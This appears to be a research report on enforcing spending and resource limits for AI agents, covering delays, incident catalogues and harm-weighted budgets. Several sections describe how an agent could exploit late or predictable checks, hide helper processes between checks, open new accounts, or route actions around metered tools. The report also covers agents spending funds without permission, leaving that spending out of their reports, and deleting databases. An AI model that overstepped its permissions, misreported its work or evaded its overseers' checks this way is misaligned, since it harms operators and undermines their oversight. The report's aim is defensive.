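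The final bill can be larger still, because sellers sometimes collect more than the amount approved. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives an example in which a purchase approved at $75 settles at $92, or 23% more. If every purchase rose by that much, including those made before the agent crossed the limit, the $1,100 would become about $1,350.

When a seller collects an approved card payment, the operator can dispute the charge but cannot block it. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that neither spending limits nor deactivating the card will stop the collection. Sellers normally collect within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. Some charges arrive without earlier approval, and Lithic's *Spend Limits*, from another company that issues cards, warns that spending limits cannot block those.

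An operator can remove most of the 30-second delay by having its own program approve or decline each charge before Stripe lets it through. That program could keep an up-to-date total and reserve the amount of each purchase, like the reservation systems described earlier. If it doesn't respond within two seconds, the default limit, Stripe applies the card's ordinary rules. Stripe also offers single-use cards. An agent with five of them can make at most five purchases, even if the running total is out of date.

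### Khan's catalogue of 63 incidents

The best public record of actual overspending is the catalogue in *Token Budgets*. Khan collected it from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, where users report faults to the developers. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and either offered a budget setting or had received a complaint about runaway costs.

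Khan searched the trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Each report kept had to give a dollar loss or a measured growth in tokens, describe a specific failure, or include a developer's admission of the general problem. Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. Another 28 are gaps that developers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature and 5 are borderline.

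A second person then labelled the reports without seeing the original labels. The two labellers agreed well on each report's type, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, though they used slightly different categories from the ones above. They had the most trouble telling an unfixed fault from a request for a new feature, so the figure of 63 depends partly on how Khan separated the two.

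Khan also grouped all 110 entries by main cause:

| Main cause | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growth in the text sent to the model | 13 |
| Growth in storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings lost on the way to the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough, because the two people agreed only moderately on the causes (a score of 0.44). Many incidents plausibly have more than one cause. For example, an agent stuck in a retry loop may also send a longer conversation with every attempt.

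One user reported losing about $2,150, which is the largest documented loss and most of the money lost in the catalogue. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault in how Claude Code condensed long conversations. The largest single call came from a component that monitored and summarised an agent's work. It sent up to 2 million tokens to a model at once and became a major cost itself.

Developers often fixed these faults quickly, correcting the Claude Code fault in two days and several others within a day of the report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. But a catalogue built from complaints would rarely include one, because users seldom report a limit that worked.

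Khan's method also rules out estimating how often agents overspend, because the search looked for projects with budget problems and nobody knows how many runs those projects' users completed without trouble. The sample leaves out closed products and anything that companies reported privately. Large companies may prefer to settle a surprise bill with their provider, so $2,150 is a poor guide to the largest actual loss.

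Khan examined 20 popular agent projects, chosen without regard to budget problems, to test whether the search terms had created the pattern. Twelve had at least one report that seemed to qualify, though only one person labelled the reports, often from the title and first comment alone. The result suggests that overspending extends beyond a few badly built projects, but it doesn't measure the share of runs that go over budget.

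The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, with 15 more by April 2026. Khan does not treat the increase as a sign that agents are becoming less reliable, because many more people were using them by the end of the period.

### Missing limits and late limits

A budget overrun can happen because there was no limit, the limit counted the wrong thing, or it acted late. Khan's catalogue sorts incidents by what drove up the cost, so it does not show how many belong to each group. Twelve entries concern tools with no adequate budget feature. In others, operators used a cap on the number of steps in place of a cost limit. One report describes a token limiter that failed to run on every round of the agent's loop, which is closer to a late limit.

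The $235 loss, spread evenly over four days, comes to about 4 cents a minute. At that rate, a $20 limit that took effect 10 minutes late would have let the user overspend by about 40 cents, and an 8-hour delay would have brought the total to about $40. Spending was probably less even than this, but almost any automatic stop would have prevented most of the loss. For a single agent that spends slowly, having a limit matters far more than how quickly it takes effect. The delay becomes the bigger concern when many agents run at once or each action is expensive.

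Public accounts of late limits are scarcer and harder to check than accounts of missing ones. In *How monthly usage limit works*, an older thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes setting a hard limit of $20. The customer says OpenAI sent an email saying it would reject further requests, but days after the account passed the limit, requests were still going through and usage had reached almost $90.

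That account predates OpenAI's present hard limits. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, customers report that OpenAI had removed a spending control they relied on. One recalls that it usually stopped traffic a little above the limit. Others warn that the remaining budget settings were not hard caps. Operators therefore need to check periodically whether a setting still stops traffic or only sends an alert.

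*LangSmith continues making OpenAI API calls after OpenAI billing threshold is reached* (Bitcot_Kaushal, 2026) describes a hard limit, under OpenAI's present system, that blocked requests from one program but not from LangSmith, a tool for testing and monitoring applications built on language models. Another user asked whether LangSmith was sending requests in batches and cited OpenAI's warning that enforcement is not instantaneous. The exchange gives no amounts and does not establish the cause. Delayed enforcement could explain why only one program was blocked, but the two programs may also have been using different accounts or projects.

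Limits can also take effect too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reports that Google blocked a project after it had spent ¥9,089 of a ¥20,000 cap. The block had lasted about 15 hours when the customer wrote the report. The cause is also unclear in this case. Such errors give operators a reason to set caps far above their expected spending or remove them, which leaves less protection when an agent does overspend.

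### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The most expensive well-documented failure to stop an automated system in time happened in stock trading. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital began sending orders that nobody had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that, while processing 212 small orders from individual investors, the program sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades, involving over 397 million shares in 154 companies.

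By the time Knight stopped the program, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight still held these positions after the orders stopped, so it could lose more if prices moved against it. It eventually lost more than $460 million on them.

The fault lay in old code that Knight had stopped using but that was still in the program, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. Advisor.ca reports that an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened that day, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff had little reason to treat them as urgent.

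Knight also had a tool for monitoring its financial risk, but it wasn't connected to the program that sent orders. As Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains, orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its preset capital thresholds. They continued while technical staff looked for the problem. Knight's loss is therefore an example of a missing limit more than a late one, because the firm depended on people to stop orders after a threshold was passed.

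The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required more than this. Brokers that can send orders to stock exchanges must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it appears to be an error or a duplicate, or if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule, in the first enforcement action under it.

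The checks in the rule need different amounts of information. A program can reject a far too large order using that order alone. It needs a record of recent orders to catch duplicates. It needs an up-to-date total for the whole firm, including orders sent but not yet filled, to enforce a capital threshold. Only the capital check has the same problems with stale counts and reservations as shared budgets for agents.

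The check has to come before the order, because even a fast automatic stop can let through large trades. Knight's program built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or almost $150 million a minute. At that average rate, an automatic stop that acted after 10 minutes would have let through about $1.5 billion, and one that acted after 30 seconds about $74 million. The program made around 1,500 trades a second, too many for a person to review as they happened.

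Knight could also have caught the fault without calculating its financial risk. The program made almost 19,000 trades for each order it was supposed to fill. A cap of 100 trades per order, enforced as the program sent them, would have ended the episode after at most 21,200 trades, which would have taken about 14 seconds at the average rate. The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, similarly concludes that firms need controls to halt a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior".

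An operator can apply the same idea to an AI agent by basing its limit on the size of the task. An agent answering 212 customer emails should send about 212 replies, so a checkpoint could refuse any reply after the 250th. A limit like this is harder to set for open-ended work such as programming, where nobody knows in advance how many actions a task should take.

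## Can an agent exploit the delay?

Knight Capital's program had nothing to gain from its extra orders, but an AI agent usually has a goal that the extra resources it gets before a late limit takes effect may help it reach. People have exploited such delays for profit. AI agents often exceed budgets stated in their instructions, and at least one has spent funds it had no permission to use. However, no published experiment appears to have tested whether agents exploit the delay in a limit.

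### Accidental, incidental and deliberate overshoot

An unaware agent overshoots by accident, because it doesn't know its limit or has lost track of what it has used. A typical case is an agent stuck in a retry loop, the most common cause of overspending in *Token Budgets*. The extra usage usually achieves nothing.

A goal-driven agent can gain from overspending without seeking it. Suppose an operator scores a coding agent on the number of tests its program passes, and the agent's spending limit takes effect 10 minutes late. If the operator counts work finished in those 10 minutes, overspending can raise the agent's score even if the agent doesn't know about the delay. Training the agent on these scores will then reinforce whatever behaviour led to the overspending.

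An agent that deliberately exploits the delay might keep its spending just below the limit until a check has passed, then start as many calls as it can.

The overshoot bound from earlier covers all of these agents, because it already assumes the peak rate and the longest delay. A deliberate agent can exceed the bound only by changing one of its terms, for example by starting more agents. But it can cause the worst case every time. In the earlier example, a monitor checks 20 agents every 10 minutes and takes 2 minutes to stop them. If the agents spend a steady combined $10 a minute and happen to cross the limit at a random point between checks, they overshoot by about $70 on average. If they cross it just after a check and speed up to a combined $60 a minute, they overshoot by $720, not counting unfinished calls.

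### What a deliberate agent needs

To exploit the delay deliberately, an agent must know something about it, though not its exact length. Several providers publish the length, and an agent with web access can look it up. An agent that can see a running balance can also measure the delay by timing how long each call takes to appear there.

Operators have good reasons to show agents a balance. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows an agent, at each step, how much of each tool's budget it has used and how much is left. An operator can show a balance without revealing the delay by calculating it from the agent's own calls and hiding the count that triggers the stop. Secrecy is still a weak defence, because one stop may be enough to reveal the delay. Operators should set their safety margin as if the agents knew the delay.

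The agent also needs a high peak rate to gain much from the delay. An agent that can spend at most $3 a minute gains at most $36 plus the cost of its unfinished calls from a 12-minute delay. The caps on peak rate described earlier reduce this gain if they use current counts.

Finally, an agent benefits from the delay only if what it gains lasts after it is stopped. A completed payment or a copied file lasts, but an unfinished calculation on a rented machine is lost if the operator wipes the machine. The operator can therefore hold back each result until the full count for that period has arrived, then discard anything the agent produced after crossing the limit. This slows legitimate work and cannot recall an email or a payment that has already left the operator's systems.

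Holding results for a few minutes also doesn't help if nobody notices the excess until much later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it called critical until months later.

### Resets and extra identities

A limit that resets lets an agent repeat the overshoot, and an agent with several accounts can do so on each of them. Without any carry-over between periods:

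total excess ≤ number of identities × number of periods × overshoot per period

Suppose 20 agents each have a limit of $25 a day, a peak rate of $3 a minute and a 12-minute delay. Each can exceed its limit by $36 a day. Over 30 days, the limits allow a total of $15,000, but the agents can spend another $21,600.

If the operator deducts each overshoot from the next day's allowance, as in a token bucket whose balance can go negative, each agent overspends by at most $36 over the whole month, and the group by at most $720.

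This works only if the debt stays with the agent. An agent that can open a new account can abandon the old one with its negative balance. The operator can prevent this by requiring approval for each new account and charging all of the agent's accounts to one shared budget.

Separate budgets also fail to contain a group of agents that can communicate. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel. Agents in contact could split one job across many budgets, or one agent could find out how long a delay lasts and tell the rest. An operator who cannot rule this out should check whether the combined budgets and overshoots of all the agents are acceptable.

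### How the timing of checks affects a burst

Suppose a monitor checks spending every 10 minutes on average, and an agent chooses when to start a burst of spending. The time the agent has before the next check depends on how predictable the checks are.

If the checks come every T minutes at known times, the agent can start just after one and run for the full T minutes. If the agent knows the interval but not the times, its start is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks. Its average run is then T/2, although a start just after a check still gives it almost T. The agent may eventually learn the time of one check, which is enough to work out all the others, so the operator would have to shift the schedule after every stop.

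Memoryless random checks avoid that problem. At every moment, the chance of a check in the next second is the same, however long ago the last one took place. With a mean interval of T, the chance that a burst runs for longer than t minutes is e^(−t/T), and the average run is:

∫₀^∞ e^(−t/T) dt = T

When checks come at random, the agent learns nothing useful from past checks, but its average burst lasts as long as it would with fixed checks at known times. That is twice the average for a secret fixed schedule, because random gaps vary in length and a burst is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. Bursts also have no maximum length. With a mean of 10 minutes, 37% last more than 10 minutes and 5% last more than 30, so no safety margin is always large enough.

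As a compromise, the operator can make one check at a random moment in each block of T minutes. Suppose the agent knows when the blocks begin but cannot see the checks, and starts a burst when a fraction x of the block has passed. With probability 1 − x, the check is still to come and the average wait is (1 − x)T/2. With probability x, the check has already happened, so the agent has the rest of the block and an average of half the next one. The overall average is:

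T(1 + x − x²)/2

This is largest halfway through a block, at 0.625T. No burst can last longer than 2T.

The table applies these results to the 20 agents, which spend $60 a minute and take 2 minutes to stop. It leaves out unfinished calls.

| Schedule, averaging one check per 10 minutes | Average burst before a check | Longest burst before a check | Average overshoot | Largest overshoot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
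| Fixed, times known | 10 min | 10 min | $720 | $720 |
| Fixed, times secret | 5 min | 10 min | $420 | $720 |
| One random check in each 10-minute block | up to 6.25 min | 20 min | up to $495 | $1,320 |
| Memoryless random | 10 min | no bound | $720 | no bound |

The random-block schedule gives less protection if the agent can see the checks happen. The agent can wait for a check that comes early in a block, and it then has up to 15 minutes on average before the next one.

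Checking a budget more often is better than checking it at unpredictable times. Fixed checks every 5 minutes limit each burst of overspending to 5 minutes, even if the agent knows exactly when they happen.

Unpredictable checks are more valuable when a limit applies to current activity, such as the number of agents running at once, because a check may not show what happened since the last one. If an agent knows when the checks occur, it can start 50 helpers after each check and shut them down before the next, without the monitor ever detecting them. With memoryless checks every 10 minutes on average, a 5-minute burst goes unnoticed 61% of the time, but ten such bursts all go unnoticed only 0.7% of the time. A cumulative count is a simpler solution, because the next check includes everything the helpers used.

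### How people have exploited late checks

In 2009 and 2010, a group in California and Nevada used cash kiosks in casinos to overdraw accounts at Citibank. According to *14 Charged in Million Dollar “Gone in 60 Seconds” Bank Fraud* (2012), a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, they exploited a gap in the bank's security, which required making several withdrawals within 60 seconds. The same office's *Ringleader Pleads Guilty To Million Dollar Bank Fraud* gives the total as more than $1 million, taken from over 20 accounts. The group withdrew ten times as much from one account as they had deposited in it.

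The group had everything an agent would need to exploit a delay deliberately. Its members knew how long the delay lasted, could quickly withdraw cash and leave with it, and could repeat the fraud with each new account. Courts later sent several of them to prison and ordered them to repay money. Such penalties deter some people, but it's unclear whether any penalty would deter an AI agent.

Similar flaws are common in online shops. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) examined 12 popular shopping programs and found 22 flaws that a customer could exploit by sending requests at the same time. About two million websites used the affected software, an estimated more than half of all online shops. In three of the programs, a customer could spend the same gift card repeatedly.

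Most of these flaws are versions of the check-then-act race described earlier. They can go unnoticed for years because ordinary customers rarely send two requests at the same moment. Someone looking for the flaw can do so deliberately. Seventeen of the 22 would have remained even with the strictest database settings, because the programs did not group the check and the purchase into one step. Warszawski and Bailis counted flaws rather than thefts, but they describe a 2014 attack that emptied the bitcoin exchange Flexcoin and forced it to close. Researchers, including Chen, Kwon and Lee in *RACEDB*, are still building tools to find such flaws.

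Some limits are not designed to withstand deliberate misuse. Ceph's *Quotas*, part of the manual for an open-source storage system, describes its limits on stored data as "cooperative and non-adversarial", and the manual for a newer release repeats the warning. The limits rely on the user's own program to stop writing, and even a cooperative program stops a short time late. A modified program can keep writing indefinitely. A budget that an agent's own software enforces has the same weakness if the agent can change that software.

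### Do agents keep track of a stated budget?

An agent can time a burst only if it can estimate how close it is to its limit. In experiments published in 2026, many agents did this poorly.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five leading models in four settings, including programming and warehouse management, then replayed them and asked the model at each step how much more of its budget it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that were going to fail, they tended to predict failure only in the last fifth of the budget.

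These predictions can still help limit accidental overspending. Stopping a run when the model declared its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that overspends deliberately could defeat this check by claiming that the task was still possible.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a list of prices for their tools. On 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, agents built on Anthropic's Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time, and those built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time. Going over budget counted as failing the task, so the agents could not raise their scores by overspending. The overruns therefore look more like poor control than exploitation.

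The agents responded to the size of the budget, but not in a useful way. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 90 units to 480, average spending rose from 122 units to 191 for Sonnet and from 116 to 248 for Gemini, although the tasks needed no more. GPT-5.4 spent too little. On 115 tasks that required an expensive research tool, it used the tool at most three times, even when the budget easily covered the price.

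Training can help an agent stay within a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training on task success alone left compliance weak, and the model used similar amounts whatever its budget. Penalising overruns made the models more likely to stay within budget and to succeed within it. A fixed penalty for any overrun generally produced the best compliance, but no method achieved full compliance at every budget in every setting.

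Better budgeting could also help an agent that deliberately exploits the delay. A model that can fit its work to a stated budget may be able to fit it to that budget plus the extra amount a known delay allows. Lamb and colleagues gave their models exact, current balances, so their experiments do not show whether the models would do this.

### When overspending improves the result

A goal-driven agent benefits from a late limit only if more resources improve its results. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using small open models that repaired faulty programs. In the main experiment, the limit was 1,532 tokens, and each row below covers 544 runs.

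| What the agent was told | Limit enforced? | Average tokens per run | Programs repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about a limit | No | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| The limit | No | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| The limit | Yes | 609 | 57.9% |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 602 | 60.7% |

When nothing enforced the limit, agents told about it used an average of six times the permitted amount, 8% less than agents not told about it. Nabi and colleagues did not test an unrelated sentence without enforcement, so the difference may have come from adding any sentence to the instructions. More than a fifth of the informed agents' runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so the average overstates what a typical run used.

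A limit that is never enforced is the extreme case of a late one. Informed agents repaired 76.5% of the programs without enforcement and 57.9% when the limit stopped them. A delay long enough for another attempt or two would probably give agents part of that gain, whether or not they had planned to use the delay.

*Agent in a Bottle* found a similar but less consistent effect in larger models. In 21 of its 60 runs, the agent reached its token budget, although it could check how much was left at any time. The researchers repeated those runs with the budget stated but not enforced. On a test of recognising AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT 5.6 Sol more than doubled its score for extracting product details, but improved much less at judging whether products matched a search.

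Some of this improvement may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only the runs that had exhausted their budgets, eight of which had produced no answer, so a second attempt was likely to score higher even with the same budget. It is also unclear from the scores whether the agents chose to overspend or lost count. In one of the original runs, GPT 5.6 Sol reasoned that it should watch its budget, then launched a script that soon used up the rest.

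The operator can remove the incentive by giving no credit to a run that goes over its limit. Lamb and colleagues compared this rule with cutting off training runs at the limit. The models' success within budget averaged 3.3 percentage points below the best method at each budget under the no-credit rule, and 7.6 points below with the cut-off. An operator who trains agents under a late limit should therefore record when each run crossed it, so that the reward doesn't include work the agent did afterwards.

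### Reports of agents taking resources

Some agents have obtained resources beyond what their operators allowed. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists acquiring or using resources "it was not meant to" among its examples of an agent overreaching. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency on a task without permission. The agent then left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

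The cryptocurrency had little real-world value. The incident is a better example of a goal-driven agent than of one that exploits a delay, because the agent had no permission to spend the funds. But it shows why an operator should measure spending at a checkpoint and never rely on the agent's own report of it.

### The missing test of a late limit

Sarkar's simulation of advertising budgets is the closest experiment to a direct test. Overspending grew as the simulated devices' information became older, but the devices did not try to time their purchases, so the results apply only to agents unaware of the delay.

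A direct test would give agents the same task and limit, vary the enforcement delay, and tell only some of the agents about it. If the informed agents spent more after crossing the limit than the uninformed ones, or shifted their spending to just after each check, that would be evidence of deliberate exploitation. The uninformed agents should receive an unrelated sentence of the same length. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, adding such a sentence under an enforced limit raised the share of repaired programs by 7.2 percentage points. Without this control, researchers could mistake the effect of a longer prompt for a response to the delay.

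## How much protection does a resource limit give?

A resource limit caps how much an agent uses, but the harm an agent can do also depends on what it can do with each unit:

worst-case harm = (limit + overshoot) × maximum harm per unit

The last term has to cover the most harmful use of a unit, even if that use is unusual. For some agents, this term matters far more than the overshoot.

### Three agents with working limits

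Suppose one agent buys model calls that only return text, so the operator loses only the money it wastes. A second agent emails customers, and its worst possible email would cost $200, perhaps by promising money the company does not owe. A third maintains a database worth $2 million and can delete it with one command.

| Agent | Limit | Overshoot | Maximum harm per unit | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
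| Buys model calls | $500 | $130 | $1 per dollar | $630 |
| Emails customers | 100 emails | 20 emails | $200 per email | $24,000 |
| Maintains a database | 10 commands | none | $2 million per command | $2 million |

The third limit works perfectly but gives no protection, because a single permitted command is enough to destroy the database. Lowering the limit to one command would therefore change nothing. The formula allows for $20 million of harm, although the agent can destroy the database only once.

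Agents have reportedly done this kind of damage quickly and cheaply. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in 9 seconds, which would cost 45 cents at the $3 a minute used in earlier examples. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, which would cost about $5 at the same rate. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. A spending limit high enough for useful work would rarely stop an agent before it did such damage.

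*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) breaks expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how widely the harm spreads. It concludes that when harm is irreversible, neither catching harmful actions nor being able to undo other damage can replace prevention. For the database agent, prevention means giving it a credential that cannot delete, or requiring a person to approve each deletion. A backup that the agent cannot reach would also help, because it would make the deletion reversible.

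### Counting actions, recipients or risk points

A limit protects better if it is measured in a unit that tracks harm. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues for pricing actions that have outside consequences rather than the tokens a model uses to choose them.

A limit on the number of actions doesn't limit how much each one affects. If each email can go to 5,000 people, 120 emails can reach 600,000. One command can delete thousands of files. The operator should count recipients and files, or cap how many a single action can affect.

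*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits both single actions and totals. The system extracts rules from the user's request, such as "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most three emails". Limits on totals can catch harm that checks on single actions miss. For instance, an agent with permission to restart a service could keep it offline by restarting it repeatedly.

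Risk points are meant to put different actions on one scale. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) scores each resource from 0 to 1. The number of people or systems affected makes up 40% of the score, the difficulty of reversing the damage another 40%, and the sensitivity of the data the remaining 20%. In Muruaga's example, a calendar entry scores 0.14, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

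On that scale, six or seven calendar edits count as much as one action on a production database. A budget of 2.8 points for 20 calendar edits would also cover three actions on production databases. The real difference in harm could be far larger. If a wrong calendar entry costs $10 and losing the database costs $2 million, the database should weigh 200,000 times as much. With those weights, any budget sized for calendar edits would rule out touching the database, so a plain prohibition would be simpler. In addition to limiting the sum, Muruaga's design caps irreversible actions separately and requires approval for high-impact ones.

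*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) shows how suddenly a points budget can stop providing protection. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs of database agents under different budgets, counting each table deletion as roughly 6,400 points.

| Budget in points | Runs with a destructive action | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,250 | 0% | $0 |
| 6,250 | 0% | $227 |
| 6,500 | 53% | $947 |
| 8,000 | 53% | $948 |

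Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, quadrupled the average loss, because the new budget was enough to let the agents delete a table. With no limit, the three models tested lost an average of about $1,075.

A limit could also be measured by the probability that an action breaks a rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a budget for the expected number of rule-breaking tasks across all of a company's agents. This avoids comparing calendars with databases, but it requires a reliable probability for every action. It also treats minor and serious violations alike unless the company weights each one, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

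Harm can also depend on the order of actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak confidential data. A running total does not show this. Muruaga's system also records which kinds of action an agent has taken and blocks prohibited combinations. It stopped all 544 attempts to steal data in one set of tests.

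### Resources outside the metered channel

A limit, like the payment ledger described earlier, covers only actions that pass through its checkpoint. The formula therefore leaves out harm an agent does by using another account's credential, using a free service, or persuading another agent to do the work.

Takashita examined the tools available in one coding-agent session and sorted their possible effects into ten classes. One tool, a shell that can run any command, could produce five of the ten by itself. Limiting the other tools that produce those effects would therefore leave all five possible through the shell. Removing only the shell would eliminate only one of the five, because other tools could produce the other four. The session's software could still refuse individual calls, so the count measures what the tools could do, not what the agent had permission to do.

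An agent that writes code can also use it to bypass a limit. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, the agent writes a small program that sends email directly instead of using the email tool the company monitors. They therefore state as an assumption that the company has built its systems so that every action passes through the checkpoint.

Operators can be more confident that a counter records all usage if they place it at the resource. A company's mail server can count every message, whichever program sent it, as long as the network blocks other ways of sending mail. The agent's credentials should also work only where usage is counted.

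### Which policies a counter can guarantee

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which policies a checkpoint can enforce if it must decide on each action beforehand and cannot reverse it afterwards. To enforce a policy fully, the checkpoint must stop every violation and never interfere with a compliant series of actions.

Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation happens at a definite moment, so that the checkpoint can block the action that would cause it. The checkpoint's memory must also be able to distinguish compliant histories from noncompliant ones.

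| Policy | Can the checkpoint guarantee it? | What it must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay each recipient at most $500 a day | Yes | A total for each recipient and a trusted clock |
| Send nothing after the user withdraws permission | Yes | Whether the user has withdrawn it |
| Confirm every payment eventually | No | Whether a confirmation will ever arrive |
| Never send personal data to an unapproved recipient | Only as reliably as it recognises personal data | What the message means |

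The third policy fails because it is never clearly broken, since the confirmation could still come. If the checkpoint allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, but blocking the payment may stop one that the agent would have confirmed. A counter can enforce a weaker rule, such as allowing no new payment while three are awaiting confirmation.

The fourth policy requires judgement, which produces errors. In one of Ray's experiments, a small language model checked an agent's actions for attacks. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but the checker blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A counter avoids such errors because it uses only facts such as the amount and the recipient.

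A policy can be wrong even if its enforcement is guaranteed. For example, a cap for each recipient does not limit the total, and neither do separate budgets for each task, so the operator needs an overall cap as well. Ray's proof also assumes the checkpoint has a complete, current record, so an out-of-date count weakens the guarantee.

Ray also gives a reason to keep rules simple. If rules use two counters that can rise and fall, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules could ever block anything. This is always possible to determine if counters only rise and the rules compare each one only with fixed numbers.

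### Dependable outer bound or false confidence?

The case for limits as containment is that a counter does not have to judge the agent's intentions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) includes rate limits, budget caps and restrictions on files and network access in a series of nested barriers. According to the paper, such barriers make it practical to run OpenAI's Codex without step-by-step approval because they limit the damage. AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, so that a fault that stays within one budget may still exceed another.

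Tests by Du and colleagues provide some evidence for cumulative limits. The researchers tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in outside content, and added their controls one at a time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and on the telecom tasks in another benchmark, DTap.

| Controls | AgentDyn | DTap telecom |
| --- | --- | --- |
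| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Rules on single actions from the user's request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus limits on totals from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus thresholds based on past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Rules on single actions made the largest difference. The two cumulative controls, added in the third and last steps, removed another 18 percentage points on AgentDyn but fewer than 3 on the telecom tasks. Each control's share might have been different if the controls had been added in a different order.

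When an agent reaches a threshold in the last step, the system asks it to reconsider and raises the threshold by half, so the threshold is not a firm limit. An agent that insists on continuing through five warnings could raise a threshold of 20 actions to about 150. The warnings may stop an agent that an attacker has misled, but they would not contain one that is determined to continue.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that checks during a run usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. Koch would first narrow what the agent can reach, then reserve such checks for precise rules that can be applied using facts available before the action. One example is a rule that a purchasing agent needs approval for any purchase above €5,000. That rule also needs a limit on total spending, since the agent could otherwise make ten purchases of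 €4,900, totaling €49,000, without approval.

In 510 of Muruaga's test cases, the attack tried to cause harm directly, for instance by misusing a tool the agent already had. The system would have allowed 60.4% of these attacks because the harmful action was within the agent's permissions. A running total cannot distinguish the first such action from a legitimate one.

Each position is right about some agents. For the agent that buys model calls, a limit is a dependable outer bound if it covers every way of buying them. For the database agent, the same limit controls costs but can't be relied on to contain the agent. The email agent is in between, because a limit gives useful protection only if it counts recipients and something else restricts what the agent can promise or reveal in each email.

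### What tight limits cost

Kaptein and colleagues note that a system can prevent all violations by blocking every task, but then the agents provide no benefit. Chen measured this tradeoff in a simulation of five customer-service cases. The second column gives the share of actions allowed, with more serious actions counting for more.

| Budget in points | Share allowed | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
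| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | about $302 |

Raising the budget from 400 points to 700 increased the approval rate by 14 percentage points and almost tripled the loss. The loss includes a charge for wrongly refusing customers, but the total was still lowest at the tightest budget, so that charge averaged at most $13 there. A company that loses customers over slow refunds might prefer a much higher budget.

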